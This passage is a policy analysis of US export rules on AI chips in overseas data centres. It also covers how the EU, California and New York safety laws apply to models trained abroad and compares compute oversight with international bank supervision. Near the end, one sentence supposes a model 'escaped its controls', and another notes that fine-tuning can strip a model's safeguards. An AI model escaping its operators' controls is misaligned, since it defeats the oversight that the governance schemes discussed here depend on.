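The exception for recommendation systems is harder to enforce than the threshold. BIS exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they don't pose the same security threat. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example. But recommendation systems run on the same chips as language models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also develops some of China's best language models. Checking the threshold takes only a list of customers and a count of chips, while checking the exception requires finding out what the chips are computing, and cloud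 providers generally say they don't monitor this.

### Legal doubts

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. Data centres could therefore rent chips to customers in places where shipping the chips required a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In Wiley Rein's view, the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

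BIS reached data centres abroad by regulating the chip instead of the rental. A supplier needs a licence to send hardware to a data centre with certain tenants, and an operator may need one to switch its existing hardware to serving them. The control also applies to chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value, although foreign products with little American content are usually exempt from export rules.

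The approach works less well for a data centre that was already serving Chinese companies when the rule took effect. If its use of the chips has not changed, it is not obvious that any export, reexport or transfer has taken place. This may be why BIS chose restrictions on future exports as the penalty, since it can impose them without proving that the existing service is illegal.

The House of Representatives also thought BIS needed more authority, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate renting. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. BIS's supporters could answer that Congress often confirms powers an agency already has, and that the new rule stops short of regulating the service itself.

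Morrison Foerster also says that BIS's rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator facing a penalty for such a site would presumably cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions and the May 2026 guidance allowing genuine operators to keep using their chips.

A lawsuit against the rule would be difficult. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS issue rules without asking for public comments, and exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review federal agencies. Companies can still argue that BIS has exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution, but most depend on BIS for licences and so may be reluctant to sue. Doubts about the rule's legality are more likely to appear in public comments, or as a defence if BIS tries to punish someone.

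The rule's authorship is unusual too. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Treasury also runs US financial sanctions, so the department with the most experience of using the dollar to control foreign companies has now helped write the rules for doing so with chips. The outside authorship doesn't by itself make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it.

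By 5 December, nobody seems to have reported a licence, a lawsuit or a penalty under the rule. The rule was sixteen days old, and existing services still had more than two months to comply. The blacklisting of Megaspeed on 23 November used a separate, older power.

### How host states and companies responded

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with US AI chip rules. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), he said the rules would give investors "clear direction", although he did not know how they would affect individual companies' financing. He planned to ask Washington about licensing and about services to third parties. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it has good reason to avoid a dispute with the US.

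He was less accommodating about the accusations against companies in Malaysia. He said the government had received no evidence that tenants there had re-exported chips in breach of American rules. It "cannot simply accuse", he said, and wanted names and shipping documents before it would act. Six days before the rule took effect, his ministry had been checking with customs officers whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again.

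Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it would act against those who broke its own. It is investigating false declarations about servers, which fall under its own law, but renting chips to a Chinese company without an American licence is not obviously an offence there.

Thailand and Indonesia were also cautious. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres more closely because Thailand did not want to be a hub for passing American goods to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found server racks without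 graphics processors, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

None of these governments publicly disputed that Washington could regulate data centres on their territory. By contrast, when Nayara Energy lost its Microsoft services, India had said that it did not recognise unilateral sanctions. But Nayara already had contracts that it could enforce in court, whereas Southeast Asian operators want chips that they have not yet bought.

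For local companies, the exemption for American firms may matter as much as the restrictions on Chinese tenants. Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google import chips freely while local operators wait for licences. American companies already run many of the largest sites abroad, and this advantage should increase their share. A government that built local data centres to depend less on American companies now needs the US government's permission to import chips for them.

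EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reported that shares in MN Holdings, one of the Malaysian companies affected, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November. The fall suggests that investors had not expected a rule this strict, though one day's share prices are a poor guide to its long-term effect. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

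### What BIS can do to an operator with no American presence

Suppose a Singaporean company has no office, staff or money in the United States. It runs 5,000 B200s in Malaysia, rents all of them to a Chinese developer, and ignores the February deadline.

BIS would first have to learn about the tenant from a supplier's customer checks, an informer, or an investigation by Malaysia or Singapore. Checking the chips' location would not help, because they are where they should be. The tenant may also rent through a shell company, which is why BIS requires checks on indirect owners.

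If BIS does find out, it can refuse the operator new chips and blacklist it. Blacklisting would stop Nvidia's sales and also require distributors and repair companies in other countries to get licences to supply the operator with covered goods. Those that supplied it without a licence would risk being blacklisted themselves. Many businesses avoid blacklisted companies altogether.

Fines are less useful. American law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, but courts generally don't collect another country's penalties, so the operator could refuse to pay if it had no assets in the United States. Deliberate violations can also lead to prison, so the operator's directors might have to avoid countries that would extradite them.

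The US government could also use the dollar's role in payments. Tencent's agreement with its Japanese provider is priced in dollars, and if other operators charge the same way, much of the rent passes through banks in New York. The Treasury could put an operator on its own sanctions list, which would worry banks everywhere, not only those handling the rent. Even if the tenant paid in yuan, banks outside China would still have good reason to close the operator's accounts. Nothing so far suggests that the Treasury plans to sanction an operator.

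Pressure on Malaysia would probably work faster. Malaysia can close the site, which BIS cannot do, and the threat of import restrictions gives it a reason to act. A host that depended less on American trade and chips could refuse.

If Malaysia did nothing, the operator could keep going for quite a while. Most of its chips would still work after two years, and Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years. Megaspeed was still building a large data centre in Malaysia in October 2026, more than a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The construction doesn't show that Megaspeed could still get chips, though, and the company may have hoped that Nvidia would resume sales.

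An operator's response depends largely on its other customers. If it also serves banks, governments and Western software firms, it needs new chips to keep their business, so it will probably drop its Chinese tenants or keep their rentals below the threshold. A company that exists to serve one Chinese developer has much less to lose, because it may never have planned to replace its first chips.

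## Which safety rules reach an AI system trained or run abroad

Under BIS's November 2026 rule, a data centre in Johor needs a licence to serve a large Chinese tenant. If BIS grants one, the tenant could train a powerful model there without checking whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody would break an American rule. Export law would settle only who may use the chips. A duty to make the model safe has to come from some other law, and whoever enforces that law needs power over someone involved.

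### What a safety rule can attach to

A government can apply safety rules to AI developers based in its country. It can fine a company, question its staff and demand reports long before there is anything to sell. The rules apply wherever the company trains its systems, but they don't bind foreign competitors, and a company that objects to them can move to another country.

A rule can also apply to any AI system offered in a particular market. Product safety law mostly works this way. A Korean carmaker, for example, must meet European crash standards to sell cars in Europe. The regulator's power depends on how much companies want to sell in its market, because those that stay out don't have to follow its rules.

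Rules for the compute provider bind the cloud company or data centre operator that rents out the machines. Their advantage is that a provider can notice a large training run while it is still going on. Both the host state and the operator's home state can write such rules.

Finally, a government can attach conditions to chips, through export licences or functions built into the hardware. This works on buyers in any country, but the government has its best chance to set conditions before the chips are delivered.

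Nearly all AI safety law now in force applies to developers or to systems offered in a particular market. Arguments about offshore compute are mostly about compute providers and chips, which almost no AI safety law covers.

### The EU's rules for its own market

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding tools. Under Article 2, these duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, European or not. Ansari compared the Act with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier models. Of the three, only the Act is binding law in force.

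Under the EU AI Act, developers must keep technical documentation, help companies that build on their models understand them, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to demand access to a model, evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

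These rules apply regardless of where a model was trained. Training abroad might have opened a gap only in copyright, because copying books to train a model may be legal in one country and illegal in another. The EU tried to close that gap in the preamble to its AI Act, which says that developers should follow EU copyright policy wherever the copying took place. A preamble isn't binding in the way an article is, so a developer could still contest this.

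The Act is weaker when a developer trains a model and keeps it for its own use. Ansari cites Pistillo's conclusion that the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties mean in practice. The Act's threshold also counts only the computation used in training, and a developer can get more out of a smaller model by making it reason for longer or try a question many times. In Ansari's example, a capability needs 10²⁶ training operations in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that uses more computation when the model runs. The smaller training run would fall well below the EU's threshold.

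### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the threshold is the one in Biden's executive order and is higher than the EU's. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, they must:

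- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months

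Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish a more basic report. All of them must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The definitions do not depend on where training happens, so a run in Abu Dhabi counts the same as one in Texas. The duty to report on internal use is especially relevant to offshore compute, because a company that trained and used a model abroad without offering it to the public would still have to report to California.

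The law counts unauthorised copying of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model from a data centre in the Gulf, the developer would not have to report the theft itself as an incident.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but narrower. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the entire December version and covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A model trained in the UAE and offered to New Yorkers would presumably count as deployed in the state.

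According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's SB 53 has no such limit, and New York's limit could help its law survive a constitutional challenge. American courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden commerce outside the state. California has a good precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let it ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. But the pork law applied to sales in California, whereas SB 53 can apply to a developer that has not yet released anything.

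Hochul also announced that the Act would create an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department once threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's New York licence over sanctions, so it has some experience of holding foreign companies accountable for what they do abroad. It can't make the same threat to AI developers, because they don't need a licence to operate in New York.

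Illinois now has a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and argues that this is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes so quickly. This approach also suits training abroad, because officials in Sacramento can review documents without entering a data center in Abu Dhabi, but its weakness is that the developer writes those documents.

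### Washington has drafts but no rule

As of 5 December 2026, the United States had no federal safety law for frontier models. President Biden's executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The Trump administration has objected to the states filling the gap. An executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" federal regime and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with it, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The order cannot cancel those laws itself, since only Congress or the courts can do that.

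At least two drafts in Congress would set federal safety rules for AI developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft goes further. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

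If either draft passes, its wording on overseas conduct will matter a good deal, because American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A duty to publish test results or a ban on releasing a model would apply wherever the model was trained, because the company publishes and releases in the United States. A company could more easily contest a duty to pause a dangerous training run in Abu Dhabi.

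| Rule | What it attaches to | Threshold | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does the place of training matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | The market | 10²⁵ operations | In force | No |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | 10²⁶ operations | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if the model has a link to New York | 10²⁶ operations | In force from 1 January 2027 | Only as one possible link to New York |
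| House and Senate drafts | The developer | Not settled | Not law | Depends on the wording |
| BIS's November 2026 rule | The chip and the data centre | 12 million TPP | In force | Yes, but it isn't a safety rule |

### An American developer that trains in the UAE

If a Californian company trains its next model in the UAE, using well over 10²⁶ operations, and sells access to it in Europe, its safety duties are almost exactly the same as if it had trained the model in Texas. California requires it to publish its safety framework and risk assessments, and it must meet the EU's systemic-risk duties. From January it must also comply with New York's law.

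Its data centre operator has no comparable duties. Emirati officials could impose some, since the building is on their territory. BIS could have imposed some through chip licences, but it stopped requiring licences for approved buyers in July 2026.

The location makes it harder to find out whether the developer is telling the truth. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but it probably doesn't cover people who work for an Emirati operator, because they are not the developer's employees. An American court could still order the developer to hand over its training records, and the Commission can examine the finished model without visiting the UAE.

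The developer has obligations in Europe only because it wants European customers. If it kept the model out of the EU, it would lose a large market but have no obligations there. Its obligations in California would remain.

### A Chinese developer that trains in Malaysia

A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia, train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and publish the weights for anyone to download.

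China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research that doesn't reach that public. Their reach depends more on where a service is offered than on where its developer is based. A company that runs a public chatbot in China has to satisfy Chinese regulators about that service, but it is not clear that publishing a model file for users abroad triggers any requirement.

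On paper, European and Californian law both apply to AI systems trained or run abroad. The European Commission treats offering a model for free download as putting it on the market, and the EU AI Act's exemptions for open models don't cover those with systemic risk. California's SB 53 applies regardless of the developer's nationality, and it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. A Chinese developer with enough revenue would therefore face the same requirements for a safety framework and risk assessments as OpenAI.

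Rules that apply to a foreign developer can still be hard to enforce. Alibaba has offices and customers in Europe and the United States, so a fine would hurt it, but a start-up with no assets or business outside China could ignore one. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, which could keep it off the large download sites but would not delete the copies people already have. Those people can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Ansari finds that fine-tuning disables the controls built into a model, although controls on the platform that serves it can survive.

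European rules can still reach companies that use the model in Europe. A hospital or bank that builds a product on it has duties under European law, and a company that substantially retrains a model can be responsible for the result under the Commission's guidelines. These duties protect Europeans from bad products, but they do less to protect anyone from a criminal running the model at home.

The American chip rule could stop the training run. At 40% of peak speed, the 760 or so H100s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and about ten years to perform 10²⁶. So if a Chinese developer wants to train a model above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within a few months, using American chips in one foreign data centre, somebody has to get a BIS licence first. BIS would know about the run before it started, while regulators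 in the EU and California would not. But its rule concerns the tenant's nationality and the amount of compute, and does not require the tenant to test anything.

### Asking cloud companies to check their customers

Janet Egan, who later argued for exporting compute, and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that cloud companies screen their customers as banks do. Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, and cloud providers would do the same for anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model. Providers would keep records, look out for fraud, and report customers who matched high-risk profiles set by the Commerce Department.

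They preferred this to refusing to export chips, because an exporter loses control of a chip once it is sold, whereas a cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. They also opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds, because they thought it would cost American companies business and push China towards its own suppliers.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developed the idea into four roles for a provider:

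- securing the data centre and the models in it
- keeping records of who uses how much
- verifying what customers say about their work
- refusing or cutting off customers who break the rules

They argue that providers could do much of this with information they already have. Providers bill by chip and by hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. At the same 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which is easy to notice in billing records. Usage patterns also help distinguish training a model from answering users' questions.

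Heim and colleagues say that a cloud provider can't currently check which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They hope that "confidential computing", in which hardware keeps data hidden from the operator, will one day let customers prove such things without revealing anything else. Until then, a regulator would learn from a cloud company's report that a big training run was under way and whose it was, but would still have to ask the developer about safety.

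### What happened to the American version

In an executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training very capable models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have bound foreign resellers of American cloud services. It took comments until the end of April and seems never to have issued a final rule.

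When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on an order against foreign hackers that Trump had signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. His second administration could therefore have finished that part of the rule, but nothing suggests that it tried.

Export controls have brought back some customer checks. BIS's November 2026 rule requires data centres to investigate whether their customers have Chinese owners. However, an operator that finds its customer is French or Brazilian has no duty to tell anyone what that customer trains.

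### Where customer checks would fall short

Privacy is the least serious problem for large training runs, because a provider could report the customer's name and the amount of compute without reading any data. It is much more serious when a model answers users' questions because, as Ansari notes, monitoring individual queries affects the privacy of ordinary people in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

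Conflicts between countries' laws are harder to avoid. An American cloud company in Frankfurt that reported a German customer to the US government could face the same conflict with the GDPR that it already faces under the CLOUD Act. Heim and colleagues expect such reports to worry foreign governments, and think American providers could lose public-sector contracts abroad as a result. Customers who dislike the reports could move to a provider in a country that doesn't require them, so Heim and colleagues think the reporting scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

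Customers can also split their work. A developer could do the main training run with one provider, then copy the weights to another and finish there. If ten providers each supplied a tenth of a 10²⁶-operation run, each would see only 10²⁵ operations, below a 10²⁶ reporting threshold. The developer would still be over the threshold in California, where the law counts all the compute it used on the model, but only the developer would know the total. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information with each other and with the government. This would probably need official guidance on antitrust law, because competitors would be sharing information about their customers.

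The largest gap is companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta. They don't need to rent compute, so they have no outside provider to file a report. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's own data centre division as its provider and apply the same rules. The government would then have a record, but the company would be reporting on itself, much as it already does under SB 53.

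A customer scheme would therefore be most useful for overseeing mid-sized developers that rent computing power, especially those outside the United States that use American-run clouds. It would add little oversight of the largest American companies or of a Chinese company training its models in China.

### The control on model weights

The January 2025 Diffusion Rule contained the only American export control written specifically for AI models. BIS created a new category, 4E091, for unpublished model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending these weights to anyone in any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for trusted companies and places.

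BIS designed the control with offshore compute in mind. It expected American developers to need large clusters abroad and to store models there to serve foreign customers well. It also saw some risk of theft or diversion even when a trusted company kept the weights in an allied country. The control was meant to ensure that the best American models left the country only under strict security.

BIS also added a foreign direct product rule for weights. This could have brought a model under American law because its developer had used American chips, even if the training took place in Malaysia. The official guidance in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also listed it as a warning sign if a cloud provider was helping to train a covered model for a company headquartered in certain countries. The provider was meant to consider whether the customer would send the finished weights abroad without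 a licence. This was the closest export law had come to the customer checks that Heim and Egan wanted.

BIS did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so none of this was ever applied. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed category 4E091.

An American developer can now copy its best closed model to a data centre in the UAE without the licence that the 2025 control would have required. But the government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos while BIS was not enforcing that control, so it must have used some other power. Case-by-case restrictions may be worse for developers than a standing rule, since they can't know in advance which models the government will restrict.

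The control would have improved safety somewhat, because a thief who has the weights can use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. But it applied only to closed models, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the weights. It also did not require anyone to test a model before sending it abroad.

### Export controls as safety rules

BIS also applies its chip rules mostly by nationality, location and approved lists. A French developer that tests none of its models can rent as many H100s as it likes in a Japanese data centre, but a Chinese developer that tests every model thoroughly can't rent 1,000 there unless somebody gets a licence. BIS bans a few uses whoever the customer is, such as work on chemical and biological weapons.

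Supporters could fairly reply that refusing compute is itself a safety measure, because a developer without enough chips can't build the most dangerous models, and fewer companies at the frontier would be easier to regulate. But refusal does nothing about the developers that do get chips, including all the leading American ones. A refused developer that builds a strong model some other way also has no reason to listen to American safety advice.

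The United States could use export controls to impose more safety requirements abroad. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that it should let only companies that accept minimum safety standards use its best chips. Egan and Heim cite this as an example of how control over compute could give Washington influence. BIS already attaches security and reporting conditions to licences, so it could also require licensees to test models for dangerous abilities and share the results. Licences for Chinese tenants abroad would be an obvious place to start, since these tenants now need one for almost any large run on American chips.

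BIS would face three obstacles if it used export licences to require safety tests abroad. It could learn about a breach only from the developer or an informer, because the data centre operator can't tell whether a test took place. It has also stopped requiring licences for approved buyers in the UAE, so it has lost that opportunity to set conditions. The third obstacle is political and probably the hardest. As long as Congress has passed no safety law, BIS would be holding foreign companies to a standard that no federal law imposes on American ones.

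## How offshore banks came under safety rules, and whether offshore compute could

American control over dollar clearing did not make offshore banks safe. The US government could cut off a bank it already distrusted, but it could learn very little from payments passing through New York about whether a bank in Cologne or Luxembourg was sound. In January 1990 the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which did business in about 70 countries, pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money. It stayed open for another eighteen months while its managers hid enormous losses.

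Bank supervisors dealt with this problem by agreeing, usually after an expensive failure, which of them was responsible for what. Their agreements gave no government authority over another's territory, but over time they made it much harder for an international bank to avoid a supervisor who saw its whole business. An AI developer that trains models abroad raises a similar problem.

### Herstatt, Ambrosiano and the first agreements

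On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day but never received the dollars they were owed in New York, where it was still morning. Lending between banks in New York came to a standstill, and several other institutions nearly collapsed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*.

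At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up what became the Basel Committee. Its host is the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based bank for central banks that shares the initials BIS with the American export control agency. One early aim, according to the bank's *History of the Basel Committee*, was that no banking establishment should escape supervision.

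The governors had also asked for a system to give early warning of international crises. Goodhart (2011), in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, reports that the Committee discussed one at all five of its 1975 meetings, but that members were unwilling to build it. They found it easier to divide up duties. In September 1975 they issued guidelines, soon known as the Concordat, on how the home supervisor (in the parent bank's country) and the host supervisor (in the foreign office's country) should cooperate. The Committee had no power to enforce them. It could only encourage members to use whatever authority they had, as *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* notes.

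The Concordat relied mainly on the host country to supervise each foreign office separately. This approach failed in 1982 with Banco Ambrosiano, an Italian bank that had borrowed abroad through a holding company in Luxembourg. Luxembourg did not regard the holding company as a bank, and Italian supervisors could not inspect it. The Italian parliament's record *Banco Ambrosiano* describes how, when the bank collapsed, the Italian rescue did not cover the holding company or the foreign affiliates. The holding company defaulted on a loan from a group of international banks. Watanabe, a historian of the Committee, traces the next revision of the Concordat directly to that default.

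The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983) introduced consolidated supervision, under which the home supervisor examines a bank's business as a whole, wherever the bank conducts it. The host kept its duties too:

- For a branch, which is legally part of the parent, the home supervisor checks mainly whether it is solvent and the host mainly whether it has enough cash.
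- For a subsidiary, a separate local company, both supervisors check solvency.
- If the host's supervision is inadequate, the home supervisor should extend its own or discourage the bank from staying there.
- If the home supervisor is inadequate, the host should discourage the bank's office, forbid it if the law allows, or impose conditions.

These were still only recommendations. The Committee admitted that bank secrecy laws might keep the home supervisor from getting the information it needed.

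### A common measure of safety

None of this said how safe a bank had to be. During the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, the Committee grew worried that the big international banks had too little capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Countries that demanded more capital also put their own banks at a disadvantage. In 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common standard between themselves and pressed Japan, whose banks were growing fast with thin capital, to join. The full Committee followed in 1988:

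capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

The weights depended on the borrower. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full, so the bank needed $8 million of capital. The same amount in home mortgages counted half and required $4 million, while lending to a rich country's government required none. These categories were crude, since a loan to the strongest company counted the same as a loan to one close to bankruptcy. But a supervisor in any country could calculate the requirement, and virtually every country with international banks adopted the standard.

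### BCCI and the power to refuse entry

BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg, one main bank there and another in the Cayman Islands, and its head office in London. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors. Luxembourg was the group's legal home, but it did almost all its business elsewhere. The 1983 text anticipated problems with holding companies and called for the supervisors concerned to coordinate, but banks and countries faced no consequences if the supervisors didn't.

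In July 1991 supervisors in several countries jointly closed BCCI. The following March a House of Commons committee criticised the Bank of England for taking so long, according to *House of Commons Report on BCCI Urges Regulatory Reforms* (1992). By then the Basel Committee was considering barring banks from having branches in the main industrial countries if their home country did not enforce the new standards, as *Bank for International Settlements Considers Sanctions Against Central Banks* (1992) reported. The US Congress had already passed a law in December 1991 under which a foreign bank that wants to open a US branch normally has to show the Federal Reserve that its home supervisor oversees the whole group.

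The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set four rules:

1. Every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of supervising the whole group. This supervisor should receive figures on the bank's worldwide business, check them on site or by other means, and be able to stop the bank from adopting structures that hide things.
2. Both the home and the host supervisor should agree before a bank opens an office abroad.
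3. The home supervisor should have a right to information from the foreign office.
4. If the host finds that a bank does not meet these conditions, it can refuse entry.

The fourth rule changed the incentives. Supervisors in New York and London did not need authority over Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands, because they controlled who could open a bank in their own cities. A bank that wanted to operate in either city needed a respectable home supervisor, and a small country that wanted to be home to international banks had to provide one. A host country could still admit a poorly supervised bank, but it then had to supervise the local office itself. The standards made some allowance for countries that were still building up their supervisory powers.

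*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the standards brought no significant improvement and contained gaps that banks could use to avoid regulation. Putting the standards into practice proved so difficult that the Committee and a group of offshore supervisors wrote a joint report in 1996 with 29 further recommendations, which supervisors from 140 countries endorsed. Whole-group supervision also did not prevent the crisis of 2007–09, which hit banks that had capable home supervisors but too much debt and too little ready cash.

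### Who would be the home supervisor of an AI developer

A parent bank and its foreign branch belong to the same group, but an AI developer often trains on machines that another company owns, so both companies need a supervisor. The developer's home state would naturally be responsible for the model, and the host state for the building's security, the operator's records and who can enter. If the operator is foreign, its own home state would check how it handles customers across all its sites. The 1983 Concordat, which made different supervisors responsible for solvency and liquidity, shows that such a split can work, but only if the supervisors communicate.

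The harder problem is that few countries have a supervisor for AI developers. The European Commission has the power to inspect models, but it is the home authority only for European developers such as Mistral. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff, but the government still has to ask companies to cooperate with it. California receives reports from the several leading American developers based there but has no inspectors to send to Abu Dhabi. The US federal government has no general AI safety law to enforce. If other countries applied the 1992 test to AI today, they could reasonably refuse American developers because no home supervisor examines all their work.

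### What the supervisor would inspect

The home supervisor would need to know how much compute the developer used on each model across all its providers. It would also need safety test results, a list of the places that hold copies of the weights, and reports of incidents and internal use. The developer already has most of this information. Separate cloud companies can't get it by checking their customers, because a developer can split its work between them.

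The host could help check the developer's figures. Suppose a developer tells its home supervisor that it used 10²⁶ operations to train a model in Malaysia. At 40% of peak speed, that takes about 70 million H100-hours. If the Malaysian operator billed it for 140 million, the developer either used its chips very inefficiently or left something out. An inspector would then have a reason to ask about the difference, though it wouldn't prove that the developer lied.

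Site visits would reveal less about AI than they do about banks. A bank examiner can pull a loan file and judge whether the borrower will repay, but an inspector in a server hall sees only racks of machines. Inspectors would learn more from the developer's code, test records and staff, most of which are probably at its headquarters. Home supervision therefore suits AI better than host supervision, and the host would not need many experts of its own.

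Under the banking standards, a host that admitted a developer with no adequate supervisor at home would have to supervise the work itself. Few governments in Southeast Asia or the Gulf could do this soon, although Britain has offered to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries.

### What refusing entry would mean

Refusing a bank means denying it a licence to open an office. With AI, a government could refuse in at least three ways. A host state could bar its data centres from renting large amounts of compute to a developer that is not properly supervised at home. A large market such as the EU could refuse to let the developer sell there. The United States could refuse a licence for the chips.

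These three measures would affect different developers. American companies can train at home, where most new compute goes, so a refusal by Malaysia would affect them little, but losing the European market would hurt them. Chinese developers that rely on rented chips in Southeast Asia would be hurt most by a refusal from the host or the chip supplier. None of the three would work well on a developer that publishes its weights after training at home, because, unlike a bank doing business in London, it does not need a local office for people there to use its model.

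Hosts would want something in return. In the 1983 text, the home supervisor had to tell the host about problems in the parent bank that were likely to affect the local office. Hosts of AI data centres could get similar warnings, for instance if a developer discovered that a model running on their territory had escaped its controls. They could also get chips more easily. Singapore has been asking Washington how its companies can keep access, and a shared safety standard would make that clearer than a list of approved buyers would.

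Chinese customers have signed long contracts for much of the new compute capacity in Southeast Asia. A host country that refused them on its own would lose their business to a neighbour. Offshore banking centres mostly adopted safety rules together because they faced the same risk.

### The proposals on the table

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy propose a coalition of democracies for compute, mainly to build more data centres in allied countries. It would be a loose, informal network whose members might recognise each other's safety tests, agree on common rules for transparency and outside testing, and do safety research together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries that host a lot of compute will have a say over which safety evaluations developers must pass. They also suggest that the United States negotiate export rules giving members preferred access to chips in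 return for shared standards on matters such as data centre security.

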